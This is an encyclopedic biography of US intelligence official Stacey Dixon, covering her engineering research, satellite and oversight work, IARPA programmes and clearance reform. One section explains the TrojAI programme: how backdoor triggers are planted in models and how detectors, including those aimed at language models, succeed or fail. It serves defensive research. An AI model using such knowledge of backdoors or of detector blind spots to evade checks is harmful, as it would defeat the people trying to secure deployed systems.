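# Stacey A. Dixon: A Professional Biography

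## Engineering training and satellite work, 1989–2007

Stacey A. Dixon (born 1971 in Washington, DC) is an American mechanical engineer and former intelligence official. From August 2021 to January 2025 she was Principal Deputy Director of National Intelligence (PDDNI), the Senate-confirmed second-in-command of US intelligence. She was acting director for five days at the end of that term. She wrote her doctoral thesis on the mechanics of arteries and worked on a satellite in her first government job.

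The US intelligence community (IC) consists of 18 government organisations that collect and analyse intelligence. Dixon has worked in four of them and for the House intelligence committee (HPSCI), one of the committees in Congress that oversee them. HPSCI also authorises their spending. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates and oversees the community and its budget. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) gathers foreign intelligence, much of it from human sources, and analyses it for the president and other policymakers. The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) builds and operates US intelligence satellites. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) produces intelligence from imagery and maps and supports the military. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) is the part of ODNI that funds high-risk research on problems the agencies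 share.

These bodies depend on one another. The NRO flies a satellite, NGA analysts interpret its pictures, ODNI puts the cost of both into one budget, and HPSCI decides whether to authorise the money. Dixon eventually worked at all four, starting with satellite hardware at the NRO.

### Degrees

All three of Dixon's degrees are in mechanical engineering. She received a B.S. from Stanford in June 1993, then an M.S. in June 1995 and a Ph.D. in May 2000 from the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech). She gave those dates in 2021 in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Questionnaire for Completion by Presidential Nominees*.

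Dixon listed her Ph.D. attendance as June 1998 to May 2000 in the questionnaire, but as 1995 to 2000 in her CV. The longer span is more likely, because she held a Georgia Tech fellowship until 1997 and spoke at a bioengineering workshop there in February of that year. Two years would also be very short for a doctorate based on laboratory work.

Scholarships and fellowships paid for much of her education. AT&T Bell Laboratories supported her at Stanford, and the National Science Foundation supported her for her first three years at Georgia Tech. From 1996 to 1998 she also had a fellowship from Medtronic, a maker of pacemakers and other heart devices.

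### How an artery stretches

Dixon wrote her dissertation, *Biomechanical analysis of coronary arteries using a complementary energy model and designed experiments*, under Raymond Vito. Its practical aim was a better graft for blocked coronary arteries, the vessels that feed the heart muscle. A surgeon can route blood around a blockage through a graft, which is a substitute vessel. A healthy artery widens a little with every heartbeat, and a graft that is too stiff to do the same disturbs the flow and strains the join. To design a "compliant" graft, one that stretches as the real artery does, engineers first need to measure how the real artery stretches.

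Those numbers come from a constitutive model, an equation that relates load to deformation for a particular material. Engineers express load as stress (σ), the force per unit area, and deformation as strain (ε), the change in length divided by the original length. The simplest constitutive model is Hooke's law, σ = Eε, where E is a fixed stiffness. Hooke's law holds for steel under modest loads, so E alone describes how steel stretches under those loads.

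A single number cannot describe an artery's stiffness, because arteries stiffen as they stretch. The wall of a coronary artery is less than a millimetre thick and contains two main kinds of passive load-bearing fibre. Elastic fibres are soft and take up the load at once. Collagen fibres are much stiffer, but they lie slack and wavy in a relaxed wall and carry little until the wall has stretched far enough to straighten them, after which they carry most of the load. The stiffness of collagen ranges from megapascals to gigapascals, whereas cardiovascular tissue as a whole responds to loads in the range of kilopascals.

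A formula from later work on the adult aorta shows the effect compactly. *A study to characterize the mechanical properties and material constitution* uses a model by Raghavan and colleagues:

ε = (K + A / (B + σ)) · σ

K, A and B are constants fitted to the tissue. When stress is close to zero, the bracket is close to K + A/B, so the stiffness of the wall is about 1/(K + A/B). Only the elastic fibres carry load at this stage. As stress grows, the A term adds less and less strain, and the stiffness rises towards 1/K. With invented values of K = 1, A = 1 and B = 0.25, in arbitrary units, the wall ends up five times as stiff as it began.

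This formula takes stress as its input and returns strain. Most models of soft tissue run the other way. They start from a strain-energy function, W, which *Design and Simulation of the Biomechanics of Multi-Layered Composite Poly(Vinyl Alcohol)*, a paper on coronary grafts, explains as the energy needed to deform a unit volume of material by a given strain. The slope of that function is the stress:

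σ = dW/dε

Dixon used the complementary energy function instead. It is defined as W* = σε − W, and its slope is the strain:

ε = dW*/dσ

The two functions are easiest to see on a graph with strain along the bottom and stress up the side. The origin and any point on the material's curve form opposite corners of a rectangle, which the curve divides into W, the area below the curve, and W*, the area above. The two areas are equal for a material that obeys Hooke's law, because its curve is a straight line. An artery's curve starts flat and then turns sharply upward, so W* is larger.

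Both functions hold the same information in principle, but the less familiar complementary function is probably useful because it matches how arteries are tested. The experimenter sets the pressure inside the artery and the force pulling on its ends, then measures how wide and how long it becomes. A complementary function also starts with the loads and gives the deformation. A single W* depends on both the stress around the wall and the stress along it, and its slope with respect to each stress gives the strain in that direction.

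"Designed experiments" refers to a branch of statistics concerned with choosing measurements before making them. For an artery, a designed experiment selects combinations of pulling force and pressure so that a limited number of tests can determine the model's constants, including those that describe how force and pressure interact. For example, pressure may widen a vessel less when the vessel is already stretched lengthwise. Varying either force or pressure while holding the other fixed can miss this interaction. Limiting the number of tests is important because excised tissue deteriorates and arteries differ from one another.

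*Biomechanical analysis of coronary arteries using a complementary energy model* (Dixon and Vito, 1999), a conference paper with the same title as the dissertation, reported the results. Dixon and Vito tested healthy coronary arteries within the range of forces and pressures that occur in the body. They adapted the form of their equation from earlier literature and reported an "exceptional fit" to the data. This is encouraging, but a close fit shows only that the equation can describe the arteries used to set its constants. Graft designers need it to predict the behavior of arteries it was not fitted to, which is a harder test.

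Two journal publications followed in 2003, by which time Dixon was leaving the field. *Constitutive modeling of porcine coronary arteries using designed experiments*, written with R. G. Heikes and Vito for the *Journal of Biomechanical Engineering*, applied the same combination of constitutive model and planned experiment to the coronary arteries of pigs. Researchers often use pig hearts in place of human ones because the two are similar in size and anatomy. The other publication, a review written with Vito for the *Annual Review of Biomedical Engineering*, compared recent models of blood vessels with the experimental data and sorted the models by type. Viscoelastic models, for instance, let the response depend on how fast the load is applied, and poroelastic models allow for fluid moving through the vessel wall.

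### How an artificial artery breaks

From 2000 to 2002 Dixon was a postdoctoral fellow in the chemical engineering department of the University of Minnesota, advised by Robert Tranquillo. Her doctoral work had dealt with healthy arteries under ordinary loads. In Minnesota she studied failure in "bioartificial" arteries, which researchers grow in the laboratory from living cells. She focused on the medial layer, which in a natural artery is the muscular middle of the wall and provides much of the strength that holds in the blood.

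Dixon lists two kinds of test, uniaxial and biaxial. In a uniaxial test, the experimenter pulls a strip of tissue in one direction until it tears. In a biaxial test, the experimenter pulls the tissue in two perpendicular directions at once, which is harder to do but closer to conditions in the body. Pressure in a thin closed tube stresses the wall in two directions at once, twice as much around the tube as along it, so the strength of a strip pulled in one direction does not reliably predict when the tube will burst. Fibres make prediction harder still, because tissue whose fibres mostly run one way is stronger in that direction.

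The lengthwise pull also matters to surgeons who implant engineered blood vessels. *A microstructurally motivated model of the mechanical behavior* found that stretching these vessels lengthwise raises wall stress at normal blood pressures, and recommended considering this when choosing how much to stretch them at implantation.

Dixon gave a talk on the work, "Understanding Failure in a Tissue Engineered Blood Vessel", at the City College of New York in autumn 2001, but she lists no journal paper from the fellowship. More than a decade later, Raykin (2013) studied the same problem in another Georgia Tech doctoral thesis, *A Theoretical and Experimental Model to Predict Biaxial Failure*.

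### From arteries to satellites

Dixon has said that she did not set out to join the intelligence community. In her *Statement for the Record*, written for her Senate confirmation hearing in July 2021, she wrote, "What I needed most at the time was a job." Her fellowship had ended when offers were scarce even for someone with a Ph.D. in mechanical engineering.

She placed this in "the recession of 2002", but her CV dates her first intelligence post to May 2003, which fits the "18 years" of service she claimed in the 2021 questionnaire. The recession had officially ended in late 2001, though American employers went on cutting jobs into 2003. CIA recruits can wait many months for a security clearance, so she may have applied or accepted an offer in 2002 and started work the following spring. She may still have been considering an academic career in 2002, when she received a career-initiation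 grant from a Georgia Tech programme for future academics in science and engineering.

Dixon worked at the NRO as a CIA employee, a common arrangement because the NRO draws much of its staff from the CIA and the armed forces. She belonged to the Office of Development and Engineering, within the CIA's Directorate of Science and Technology. In her CV she gives one title for the whole period from May 2003 to February 2007, Chief of the Science Division, and describes herself as science lead in the development of "a revolutionary satellite capability". She was new to both satellites and government when she started, so she may have held that title only by the end of the period. She told the Senate Intelligence Committee, more modestly, that she began as an engineer and acquisition professional in a programme office that built satellites.

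The NRO relies on contractors to build its satellites, so a large part of a government engineer's job is acquisition, which means stating exactly what the government wants and then checking that it got it. Dixon told senators that she had learned "how to turn mission needs into technical specifications and then validate the results."

Dixon said she learned sensor design, orbit selection and programme management, among other things, at the NRO. Engineers there have to turn what analysts need into technical specifications, and they have to settle orbit, sensor and budget together. Suppose analysts want to distinguish objects half a metre apart. The camera's mirror or lens must be at least roughly 1.22 × wavelength × distance ÷ the separation to be resolved, or about 67 centimetres wide for green light and a satellite 500 kilometres up. At 1,000 kilometres the satellite can view more of the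 Earth at any moment, but the mirror must be twice as wide, which makes the whole spacecraft heavier and more expensive.

She also named "requirements verification and validation". Verification means checking whether the equipment meets the specification, and validation means checking whether equipment that meets it does what the analysts needed. A satellite built to the wrong specification can pass verification but fail validation.

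Dixon next describes acceptance testing. She led a team through the final acceptance tests of a satellite payload subsystem before its delivery to the system integrator, the organisation that assembles the parts into a complete spacecraft. The payload is the part of a satellite that does the mission, such as a camera or a radio receiver, while the "bus" supplies power, steering and communications. Acceptance tests typically shake the hardware as a launch would, run it hot and cold in a vacuum chamber, and measure its performance against the specification. A fault found before delivery requires repairing only one unit, but after integration it may mean taking the spacecraft apart, and after launch repair is usually impossible.

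Dixon also drew up the strategy and plans for data analysis and "on-orbit characterization", the measurement of how an instrument performs once it is in space. Launch can shift the instrument's alignment, and temperatures in orbit never quite match those in the test chamber. Operators therefore point the instrument at things whose properties they know, such as particular stars or surveyed sites on the ground, and use the differences between the measured and known values to correct the data. Planning this work means choosing the measurements that will reveal the most about the instrument in the least time. Her designed experiments on arteries posed much the same problem, although Dixon told the Senate that her thesis and articles were "unrelated to intelligence or national security".

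Almost all details of the satellite remain secret. Dixon has not publicly given its name, what it was meant to detect, its orbit, its cost or the company that built it. The camera example above does not indicate what it carried. "Revolutionary" is her own description, and outsiders cannot check it. It is also not public whether the satellite had reached orbit when she left the NRO in February 2007, or whether anyone ever carried out her plans for testing it there.

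## Congressional oversight and research management, 2007–2019

Dixon left the NRO in February 2007 to join HPSCI's staff. She later told the Senate Intelligence Committee that she had sought an oversight job to use her technical knowledge and budget experience. According to her CV, she led HPSCI's oversight of NGA, ODNI's science and technology work, and the CIA's Directorate of Science and Technology, which had employed her until February 2007. She tracked what they spent and bought, and whether they achieved what they had planned.

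In October 2008 she also became the committee's budget director and stayed until November 2010. Her team produced the classified annexes to the intelligence authorisation acts for fiscal years 2010 and 2011.

### How Congress directs a secret budget

Congress controls federal spending in two steps. An authorisation act permits an activity and usually caps its cost, and a separate appropriation act provides the money. Many civilian agencies can operate for years on appropriations alone, but the National Security Act of 1947, as amended, lets intelligence agencies spend money only on activities that Congress has specifically authorised.

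The public text of an intelligence authorisation act contains very few figures, because publishing the amounts would help foreign governments work out what each agency was building. The act instead refers to a classified schedule that lists the money and staff allowed for each programme, and this reference gives the schedule the force of law. The rest of the classified annex explains the figures and adds instructions. Some instructions are not legally binding, but agencies have reason to follow them because the same committee reviews their next budget request.

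The work begins when the president sends Congress a budget request, normally in February. Committee staff read the agencies' justifications, question their managers and recommend changes. If an agency asks for $300 million for a satellite sensor that is already a year late, the annex might allow $200 million and hold back $50 million of that until the agency delivers a test report. The committee votes on the result, and then the House and Senate committees have to agree on one version. Dixon took part in those negotiations.

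Her CV lists the budget as $80 billion ("declassified 2010 level"). In October 2010 the government disclosed that it had spent $53.1 billion on national intelligence programmes and $27 billion on military ones in the fiscal year just ended.

It is doubtful how much of that money the annexes steered. No intelligence authorisation act became law between December 2004 and 7 October 2010, when President Obama signed the 2010 act, a week after that fiscal year had ended. In the meantime, Congress got round the 1947 law by declaring in appropriation acts that the money counted as authorised, which left HPSCI with much less leverage. Obama signed the 2011 act in June 2011, seven months after Dixon left. Agencies may well have heeded the committee's drafts before the acts were signed. The annexes remain secret, so outsiders cannot tell which programmes her team cut or expanded.

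### Four posts at NGA

In November 2010 Dixon moved to NGA, one of the agencies she had been overseeing, as chief of congressional and intergovernmental affairs. She planned the agency's dealings with the oversight committees and made sure it complied with legislation. In her CV, she credits her strategy with creating "a favorable impression of NGA among lawmakers".

She was briefly deputy director of corporate communications in 2013. Later that year she returned to technical work at InnoVision, NGA's research directorate, where she ran the Information Integration Office. She became the directorate's deputy director in April 2015 and left in January 2016.

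Dixon has described InnoVision's output only in general terms. She told senators that it delivered both "quick reaction" and future capabilities in geospatial intelligence, meaning tools for urgent needs and research for later use. She named no particular tool, so it is hard to judge what the directorate achieved while she helped run it. NGA gave her its Superior Civilian Service Medal in 2016.

### How an IARPA programme works

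Dixon joined IARPA in January 2016 as deputy to its director, Jason Matheny. In August 2018, Dan Coats, then Director of National Intelligence, chose her to succeed Matheny, according to Nextgov's *IARPA Gets a New Director* (2018). She served as the agency's fourth director from September 2018 until July 2019, when she returned to NGA as deputy director.

IARPA pays outside researchers to do its research. Government Executive's *Intel Community Scientist Subjects Contracts to Frequent Review* (2017) reports that Matheny, speaking at an event in March 2017, said he would visit an agency and ask for its top five technology problems. He would then involve the interested agencies early in the planning so that the research stayed relevant to them.

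An IARPA programme manager turns the problem into a plan, and has to answer the "Heilmeier Questions" before the agency commits money. *Disbelief to Doubt*, IARPA's podcast about its history, describes these questions as part of developing any programme. George Heilmeier ran DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in the 1970s, and his questions include what the researchers are trying to do, how people do it today, and what tests would show success. Programmes usually last three to five years, according to IARPA's *Organization* page.

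MATERIAL (Machine Translation for English Retrieval of Information in Any Language), a programme that began in October 2017 while Dixon was deputy director, shows the later steps. An analyst types a query in English, and the software finds relevant documents and recordings in a language such as Somali, then summarises them in English. This was hard because machine learning needs a great deal of data, and little exists for most languages.

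In *IARPA's Contribution to Human Language Technology Development for Low Resource Languages*, Rubino, the manager of the agency's MATERIAL programme, explains how IARPA recruits and tests its researchers. The agency publishes an open call, known as a Broad Agency Announcement, and chooses among the proposals. The selected teams compete on the same tasks but share some of what they learn. MATERIAL had four teams: Johns Hopkins University, Columbia University, Raytheon BBN, and the Information Sciences Institute of the University of Southern California.

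For each new language, IARPA gave the teams about 50 hours of transcribed telephone speech, along with translated news articles totalling about 800,000 English words. It did not let them hire experts in the language. The teams practised on Swahili and Tagalog, then worked on Somali, a "surprise language" that IARPA kept from them until September 2018. The test included some kinds of text and speech that were missing from the training data, because an analyst's real material would rarely match that data either.

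The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory, scored MATERIAL's systems on documents the teams had not seen. Matheny said in 2017 that testing took up a quarter of IARPA's budget and that the agency reviewed contracts every six months to decide whether to keep funding them.

IARPA does not put technology into use itself, so agencies have to take up the results. Matheny put the rate of successful transfer at 70 per cent but thought 50 per cent would be healthier, because a higher rate meant that IARPA was picking problems that were too easy. His figure does not measure how much the agencies later used what they received.

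### What MATERIAL achieved

Ordinary search engines rank results and leave the user to decide where to stop reading. MATERIAL's systems had to decide for themselves which documents to return. Agarwal, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ranked Lists*, give the formula that the testers used to score each query:

QV = 1 − (P_miss + β × P_fa)

P_miss is the share of relevant documents that the system failed to return, and P_fa is the share of irrelevant documents that it returned. The testers set β at 40 in the final phase. They averaged each system's query values (QV) to get its score.

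In a hypothetical collection with 50 relevant documents and 10,000 irrelevant ones, a system that finds 45 of the relevant documents has a P_miss of 0.1. If it also returns 20 irrelevant documents, its P_fa is 0.002, which the formula multiplies by 40 to give 0.08. The score is 0.82. One missed document lowers the score as much as five false alarms. Returning nothing scores zero and returning the whole collection scores −39, so a system cannot do well by giving the analyst large numbers of irrelevant documents.

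Agarwal and colleagues built the Southern California system, SARAL, and published these results from the final phase, with the other teams' names removed:

| Language | Medium | Team A | Team B | SARAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farsi | Text | 0.827 | 0.798 | 0.842 |
| Kazakh | Text | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.785 |
| Georgian | Text | 0.821 | 0.806 | 0.850 |
| Farsi | Speech | 0.687 | 0.694 | 0.719 |
| Kazakh | Speech | 0.705 | 0.697 | 0.742 |
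| Georgian | Speech | 0.653 | 0.730 | 0.795 |

SARAL came first in five of the six tests. Agarwal and colleagues combined several translation systems with other ways of matching words across languages, because a single translation gives only one English word for a term and can miss a synonym that the analyst typed. SARAL estimated the probability that each document was relevant, calculated the expected score at each possible cut-off, and returned the documents above the cut-off with the highest expected score.

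Every team did worse on speech than on text. Software has to transcribe a recording before it can match the words, and each transcription error makes the search harder.

The scores are weaker evidence about languages with even scarcer data. *Cross-language Information Retrieval* (2021), a survey of the field, cites an analysis by Rubino of results across the programme, which found that retrieval quality depended much more on the amount of training data for a language than on how closely its sounds or grammar resembled those of English. Lithuanian, for example, should have been difficult because it has many word forms, but the teams could find plenty of Lithuanian text and their scores did not suffer.

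IARPA said the teams had "exceeded expectations", according to HSToday's *Foreign Language Translation for the IC Gets a Machine Learning Boost*, but it gave no target scores, so the claim is difficult to check. The evidence that the technology outlived the programme is better. Researchers at a 2021 Johns Hopkins workshop used MATERIAL's models and lessons to build search systems for Chinese, Russian and Farsi. Intelligence Community News' *Raytheon BBN delivers IARPA MATERIAL technology* reported that the company had also produced a working search tool. Which agencies use these tools, and how often, is not public.

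### What Dixon inherited and what began under her

MATERIAL grew out of Babel, a 2011 programme that built keyword search for recorded speech and eventually covered 26 languages. Matheny was still director when MATERIAL started, so he probably made the final decision. The idea was not Dixon's, but she helped to run the programme as his deputy and then took responsibility for it as director. She left before its second and third phases were complete.

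The Hybrid Forecasting Competition combined human and machine predictions of world events. It ended in May 2020 after nearly three years of research, and IARPA reported a 10 per cent gain in accuracy over a human-only baseline. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Ward and Galstyan, 2024) describes one team's system, which gave more weight to skilled forecasters and corrected for overconfidence. In all, 1,085 people used it to forecast 398 questions.

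Two machine-learning programmes became public while Dixon was director. IARPA presented both to possible bidders on 26 February 2019, according to MeriTalk's *IARPA Sets Proposers Day Session for Two AI Related Programs*. SAILS (Secure, Assured, Intelligent Learning Systems) dealt with privacy weaknesses in AI, such as the risk that an attacker could recover private training data from a finished model. TrojAI (Trojans in Artificial Intelligence) aimed to find hidden backdoors in trained models.

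IARPA circulated a draft of the TrojAI call in December 2018, three months after Dixon took over, and published the final version on 2 May 2019. The call lists Jeff Alstott as programme manager. No published document shows Dixon's personal approval, although a new programme would normally need the director's consent. She left in July, before the selection of teams, which was not due until 1 September.

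### TrojAI and hidden backdoors

A backdoored model works normally until its input contains a trigger that the attacker chose. The U.S. Army Research Office's *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019), issued jointly with IARPA, uses the example of a self-driving car. An attacker adds a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them to the training data and labels them as speed limit signs. The finished system recognises ordinary stop signs and passes its tests, but anyone can then make the car run a stop sign by putting a sticky note on the sign.

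Checking the training data is often impractical because the data sets are too large, and many users download models that someone else has trained. TrojAI's researchers therefore had to inspect the finished model, with at most a few clean examples of the images it would handle. Their software had to output a probability that the model contained a backdoor. Unlike MATERIAL's teams, the researchers were supposed to work together and share their code.

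The call scored detectors with a penalty of −ln(p) for each model, where p is the probability that the detector gave to the correct answer. A perfect detector scores zero, and one that answers 50 per cent every time scores 0.693. Confident mistakes are heavily penalized, so a detector that gives only a 1 per cent chance to a backdoor that is present scores 4.6. Where half the models had backdoors, IARPA's target was 0.347, half the penalty for guessing. A detector would reach that by giving the correct answer a probability of about 71 per cent each time. In the first stage, it had 24 hours to examine 100 models, or roughly 15 minutes for each.

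The programme started in 2020. IARPA had planned for it to last two years, but in 2022 it added a second phase that included repairing compromised models. IARPA's *TrojAI* page lists the lead research organisations as ARM, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International.

Some detectors soon beat the target, but success in one round often did not carry over to the next. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, describe how testers ran detectors from three image-classification rounds on models from each of those rounds. One team's fourth-round software did well on models from that round but poorly on earlier ones. Another team's also handled second-round models and did passably on third-round ones. This matters in practice because defenders will not know in advance which kind of backdoor an attacker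 has used.

The teams settled on two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the numbers that make up a model. It is fast but works less well as models grow. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the bad behaviour. It takes far more computing but was arguably more successful.

In a 2024 round on language models, the best four detectors separated compromised models from clean ones perfectly. The backdoors in that round used fixed phrases as triggers and worked more than 95 per cent of the time. The testers then tried the same detectors on 12 models whose backdoors worked less reliably but could still serve an attacker able to try the trigger many times. In the worst case, the results fell to about the level of guessing, though the size of the drop is uncertain because there were so few models.

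Repair also gave mixed results. The testers scored each method by multiplying the share of the backdoor's success it removed by the share of normal accuracy it preserved. In a 2024 image round, one method from SRI scored 0.97 out of 1, while simply pruning parts of the network scored 0.52. Reese and colleagues still call complete removal an unsolved problem, because a defender cannot be sure that nothing remains. Detectors also raised false alarms on clean models that had learned misleading shortcuts on their own, such as associating cows with grass.

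TrojAI left public data sets and published methods for other researchers to build on. It did not test models with more than about seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and today's leading systems are far larger. Reese and colleagues consider the traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models, where an attacker can use an abstract idea or the course of a conversation as the trigger.

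## Leading NGA and ODNI, and work since 2025

Dixon returned to NGA in July 2019 as its eighth deputy director, under Vice Admiral Robert Sharp, and stayed until August 2021. After funding outside research at IARPA, she helped run an agency that works around the clock, with thousands of civilian, military and contractor staff in more than 120 locations, according to her CV, Georgia Tech's *Stacey A. Dixon, Ph.D*.

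As NGA's deputy, Dixon headed the career service for the agency's senior executives, according to the United States Geospatial Intelligence Foundation's profile, *Dr. Stacey A. Dixon*. She also oversaw the finance chief's work on the agency's accounts. Outside the agency, she helped Sharp manage the National System for Geospatial Intelligence, according to ODNI's *Dr. Stacey Dixon*. That system is the wider network of military and civilian organisations that produce or use intelligence from imagery and maps.

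The problem she has described in most detail from this job is deciding whose imagery requests come first. NGA serves policymakers in Washington, but it is also a "combat support agency", which means military commanders rely on it during operations. Suppose commanders want pictures of 15 sites today and policymakers want 10, and each group has its own satellite that can photograph 12. Three of the commanders' requests fail, even though the policymakers' satellite could take two more pictures. If the two groups share both satellites, only one of the 25 requests fails.

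Dixon argued for sharing in *Additional Pre-Hearing Questions for Dr. Stacey Dixon*, her written answers to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence before her 2021 confirmation hearing. She admitted that satellites moved to a crisis have to stop watching something else, and that people naturally want to control their own sources of information when lives are at risk. To address the second problem, she said NGA should tell its users how it assigns satellites and how much of each request it can meet.

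She did not name any specific decision of her own from these two years, and a deputy's influence is hard to separate from the director's. NGA gave her its Medallion for Excellence in 2021.

### Nomination and confirmation

On 21 April 2021 President Biden announced that he would nominate Dixon as PDDNI. The post had lacked a Senate-confirmed holder since Sue Gordon left in August 2019, and officials titled "principal executive" had done much of its work.

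The Senate Intelligence Committee held its hearing on 20 July. Dixon shared the 81-minute session with two other nominees, according to the transcript, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Open Hearing* (2022). Gordon, who had been Dixon's boss on several occasions, introduced her and assured the senators that she would "both do things and do things right." Gordon also credited Dixon with delivering technology that had made a difference to intelligence missions, though she gave no examples. Dixon called Gordon a mentor, so the reference was a friendly one, but Gordon also knew what the job required.

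Most of the questions were friendly too. Before asking any questions, the chairman, Mark Warner, said he would support all three nominees. Marco Rubio asked whether, outside law enforcement, intelligence agencies need a connection to a foreign threat before they collect information on an American, and Dixon agreed that they do. She agreed with Ron Wyden that a whistleblower's complaint must go to Congress if an inspector general finds it to be an "urgent concern".

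Dianne Feinstein asked Dixon about "Havana syndrome", the unexplained symptoms that American officials had reported in Cuba, Vienna and elsewhere, and which the press was attributing to directed-energy attacks. Dixon replied that directed energy was only a theory and that nobody yet knew the cause. She would not say how many NGA employees had reported symptoms, because the agency was still interviewing people. Her caution about the cause looks sensible in hindsight, since in March 2023 most of the intelligence agencies that had studied the cases judged it very unlikely that a foreign adversary was responsible.

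Richard Burr asked Dixon how she would judge whether ODNI had grown too large. She said she had seen nothing to suggest that it had, but promised to look again from the inside. In her written answers, she argued that other federal oversight offices make a poor comparison because most work within one department, while ODNI works across 18 organisations with separate management. This explains why ODNI needs a sizeable staff, but it does not show that the staff was the right size or did the job well. The argument over ODNI's size continued after she left, and in August 2025 Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard announced plans to cut the office by more than 40 per cent.

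Dixon was more specific when Martin Heinrich asked how to get new technology out of the laboratory. She said that tools researchers considered ready often had to wait for extra tests and then for the budget cycle. Agencies start planning a budget about two years before they spend it, so they may have no money set aside for a tool that passes its tests this spring. She suggested involving future users from the start, so they can follow the tests and budget for the tool before it is finished. Matheny had involved agencies early at IARPA in much the same way.

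She also worried that small companies could go out of business within a year if they did not get a contract. She told Michael Bennet that the agencies should buy commercial satellite imagery from many suppliers instead of giving one company a very large contract.

The Senate confirmed her by voice vote on 3 August, so individual senators' votes were not recorded. Avril Haines, the Director of National Intelligence, had recommended her to Biden. In a statement that day (Intelligence Community News, *Senate confirms Stacey Dixon as PDDNI*), Haines praised Dixon's knowledge of intelligence work and experience with technology. Dixon took the oath of office on 4 August.

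### What the job involves

By law, the PDDNI assists the director and exercises the director's powers when the director is absent or unable to serve. The law leaves the two of them to decide much of what the job involves. Dixon told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that Haines wanted her to concentrate on bringing together the community's budgets, policies, collection and technology. The deputy directors of ODNI and the heads of its centres and offices would report to her.

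ODNI's job is difficult because it does not run most of the agencies it coordinates. Of the 18 organisations, only ODNI and the CIA are independent. Nine, including NGA and the NRO, belong to the Defense Department, and the other seven belong to departments such as State, Justice and Energy. An NGA analyst therefore works for the Secretary of Defense, even though the Director of National Intelligence sets priorities for what the analyst studies.

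The director has some leverage from preparing the National Intelligence Program, the budget for intelligence that serves the whole government, which came to $76.5 billion in fiscal year 2024. The Defense Department has a separate Military Intelligence Program for its own forces. Dixon thought the two offices could coordinate better on dividing the costs. In a hypothetical case, the national budget might pay for a satellite and the military budget for the equipment troops use to receive its pictures. If the Defense Department cut the equipment, the satellite would still fly but would be much less useful to the troops.

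The PDDNI's main tool for settling such matters is the Deputies Committee, which Dixon had attended as NGA's deputy director and would now chair. It brings together the deputy heads of the intelligence organisations, and she described it as the body that drives decisions on how to divide resources. (The National Security Council has a separate Deputies Committee for foreign and defence policy.) The chair cannot simply order the NRO to give up money, because the NRO's director also answers to the Secretary of Defense. Much of the work is therefore persuasion, which is presumably why Dixon described the PDDNI to senators as "a bridge builder and a problem solver."

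She did not expect persuasion to get easier. She warned that the community should not count on more money and would have to leave some things undone in the short term. She also thought some money might have to move to small intelligence offices in civilian departments, because competition with other powers increasingly involved subjects those departments knew best. This would be hard to propose to deputies from larger agencies.

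The PDDNI is also supposed to protect the quality of analysis. Dixon cited a 2020 ODNI review that found analysts were good at making their reports relevant but weak at expressing uncertainty. Telling a policymaker that an attack is "possible", for instance, is of little help unless analysts also explain how likely it is and how good the evidence is. She called politicised analysis an "existential risk" to the intelligence community and accepted that a PDDNI who sees it has a duty to correct it.

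No minutes of the Deputies Committee are public, so outsiders cannot trace which budgets or programmes changed because of her. Her effect on clearance reform is easier to trace.

### Clearance reform

A security clearance is the government's decision that it can trust a person with secrets. The applicant fills in a long questionnaire, investigators check records and may interview people who know the applicant, and an official weighs the results. Warner complained at the 2021 hearing that young people could wait a year or two for one. Angus King thought the greatest harm was losing the people who gave up and took other jobs.

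The Director of National Intelligence is the government's Security Executive Agent, who sets the rules for security clearances across all departments. Warner joked that Gordon's one failure was leaving clearance reform unfinished, and that Dixon would now have to finish it. The programme Dixon took over, Trusted Workforce 2.0, began in 2018, when the backlog of investigations peaked at about 725,000.

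One of its main changes was continuous vetting. The government used to reinvestigate people with top-secret clearances about every five years. Someone who ran into serious debt in the second year might go unnoticed until the fifth, unless that person or a colleague reported it. Continuous vetting uses automated checks of criminal, financial and other records, and an investigator follows up when a check finds a possible problem.

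This also saves work. An agency with 100,000 top-secret clearance holders has to open 20,000 cases a year if it reinvestigates everyone every five years. If automated checks instead flag 3 per cent of holders each year (an invented figure), investigators have only 3,000 cases and can spend the time they save on new applicants. The checks save much less work on the new applicants themselves, who each still need a first investigation.

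Reciprocity, in which one agency accepts a clearance that another has already granted, is a separate problem. A 2018 rule generally gives agencies five working days to decide whether to accept a clearance. Warner told Dixon that parts of the intelligence community still refused to honour each other's clearances, and that people moving between projects within the Department of Homeland Security had sometimes waited up to 100 days.

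Dixon's promises in 2021 were sincere enough but vague. She told Warner that she would reduce waiting times further, without giving a target, and develop continuous vetting. She promised King that she would keep the reform going so that the backlog did not return. She made no commitment on reciprocity, which Warner raised after her answer before turning to the next nominee, and her written answer on clearances did not mention it.

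She returned to the committee for open hearings on the reform on 29 March 2023 and 10 July 2024. Continuous vetting had made the most progress by then. The Defense Department had enrolled all of its clearance holders by October 2021, but Dixon had then been in office for only two months, and most of the credit belongs to others.

Waiting times grew longer. The long-standing goal was to finish the fastest 90 per cent of new top-secret cases in an average of 114 days. By late 2024 the Defense Department agency that carries out most investigations was averaging more than 200 days, and its backlog was growing again, as King had feared.

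The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, was the most persistent critic. It had put the clearance process on its list of high-risk programmes in 2018. In 2023 it found that the Defense Department had no reliable schedule or cost estimate for the new computer system on which much of the reform depended. The department had planned to finish that system in 2019. In January 2024 GAO reported that agencies still did not always honour each other's clearances, and that ODNI lacked reliable data on how often they did.

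Dixon does not deserve all the blame for this. The Defense Department ran the investigations and was building the computer system, and ODNI shared control of the reform with the White House budget office and the government's personnel office. The missing data on reciprocity is a fairer criticism, because ODNI was responsible for collecting it and needed it to find out which agencies did not trust each other's decisions.

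### Five days as acting director

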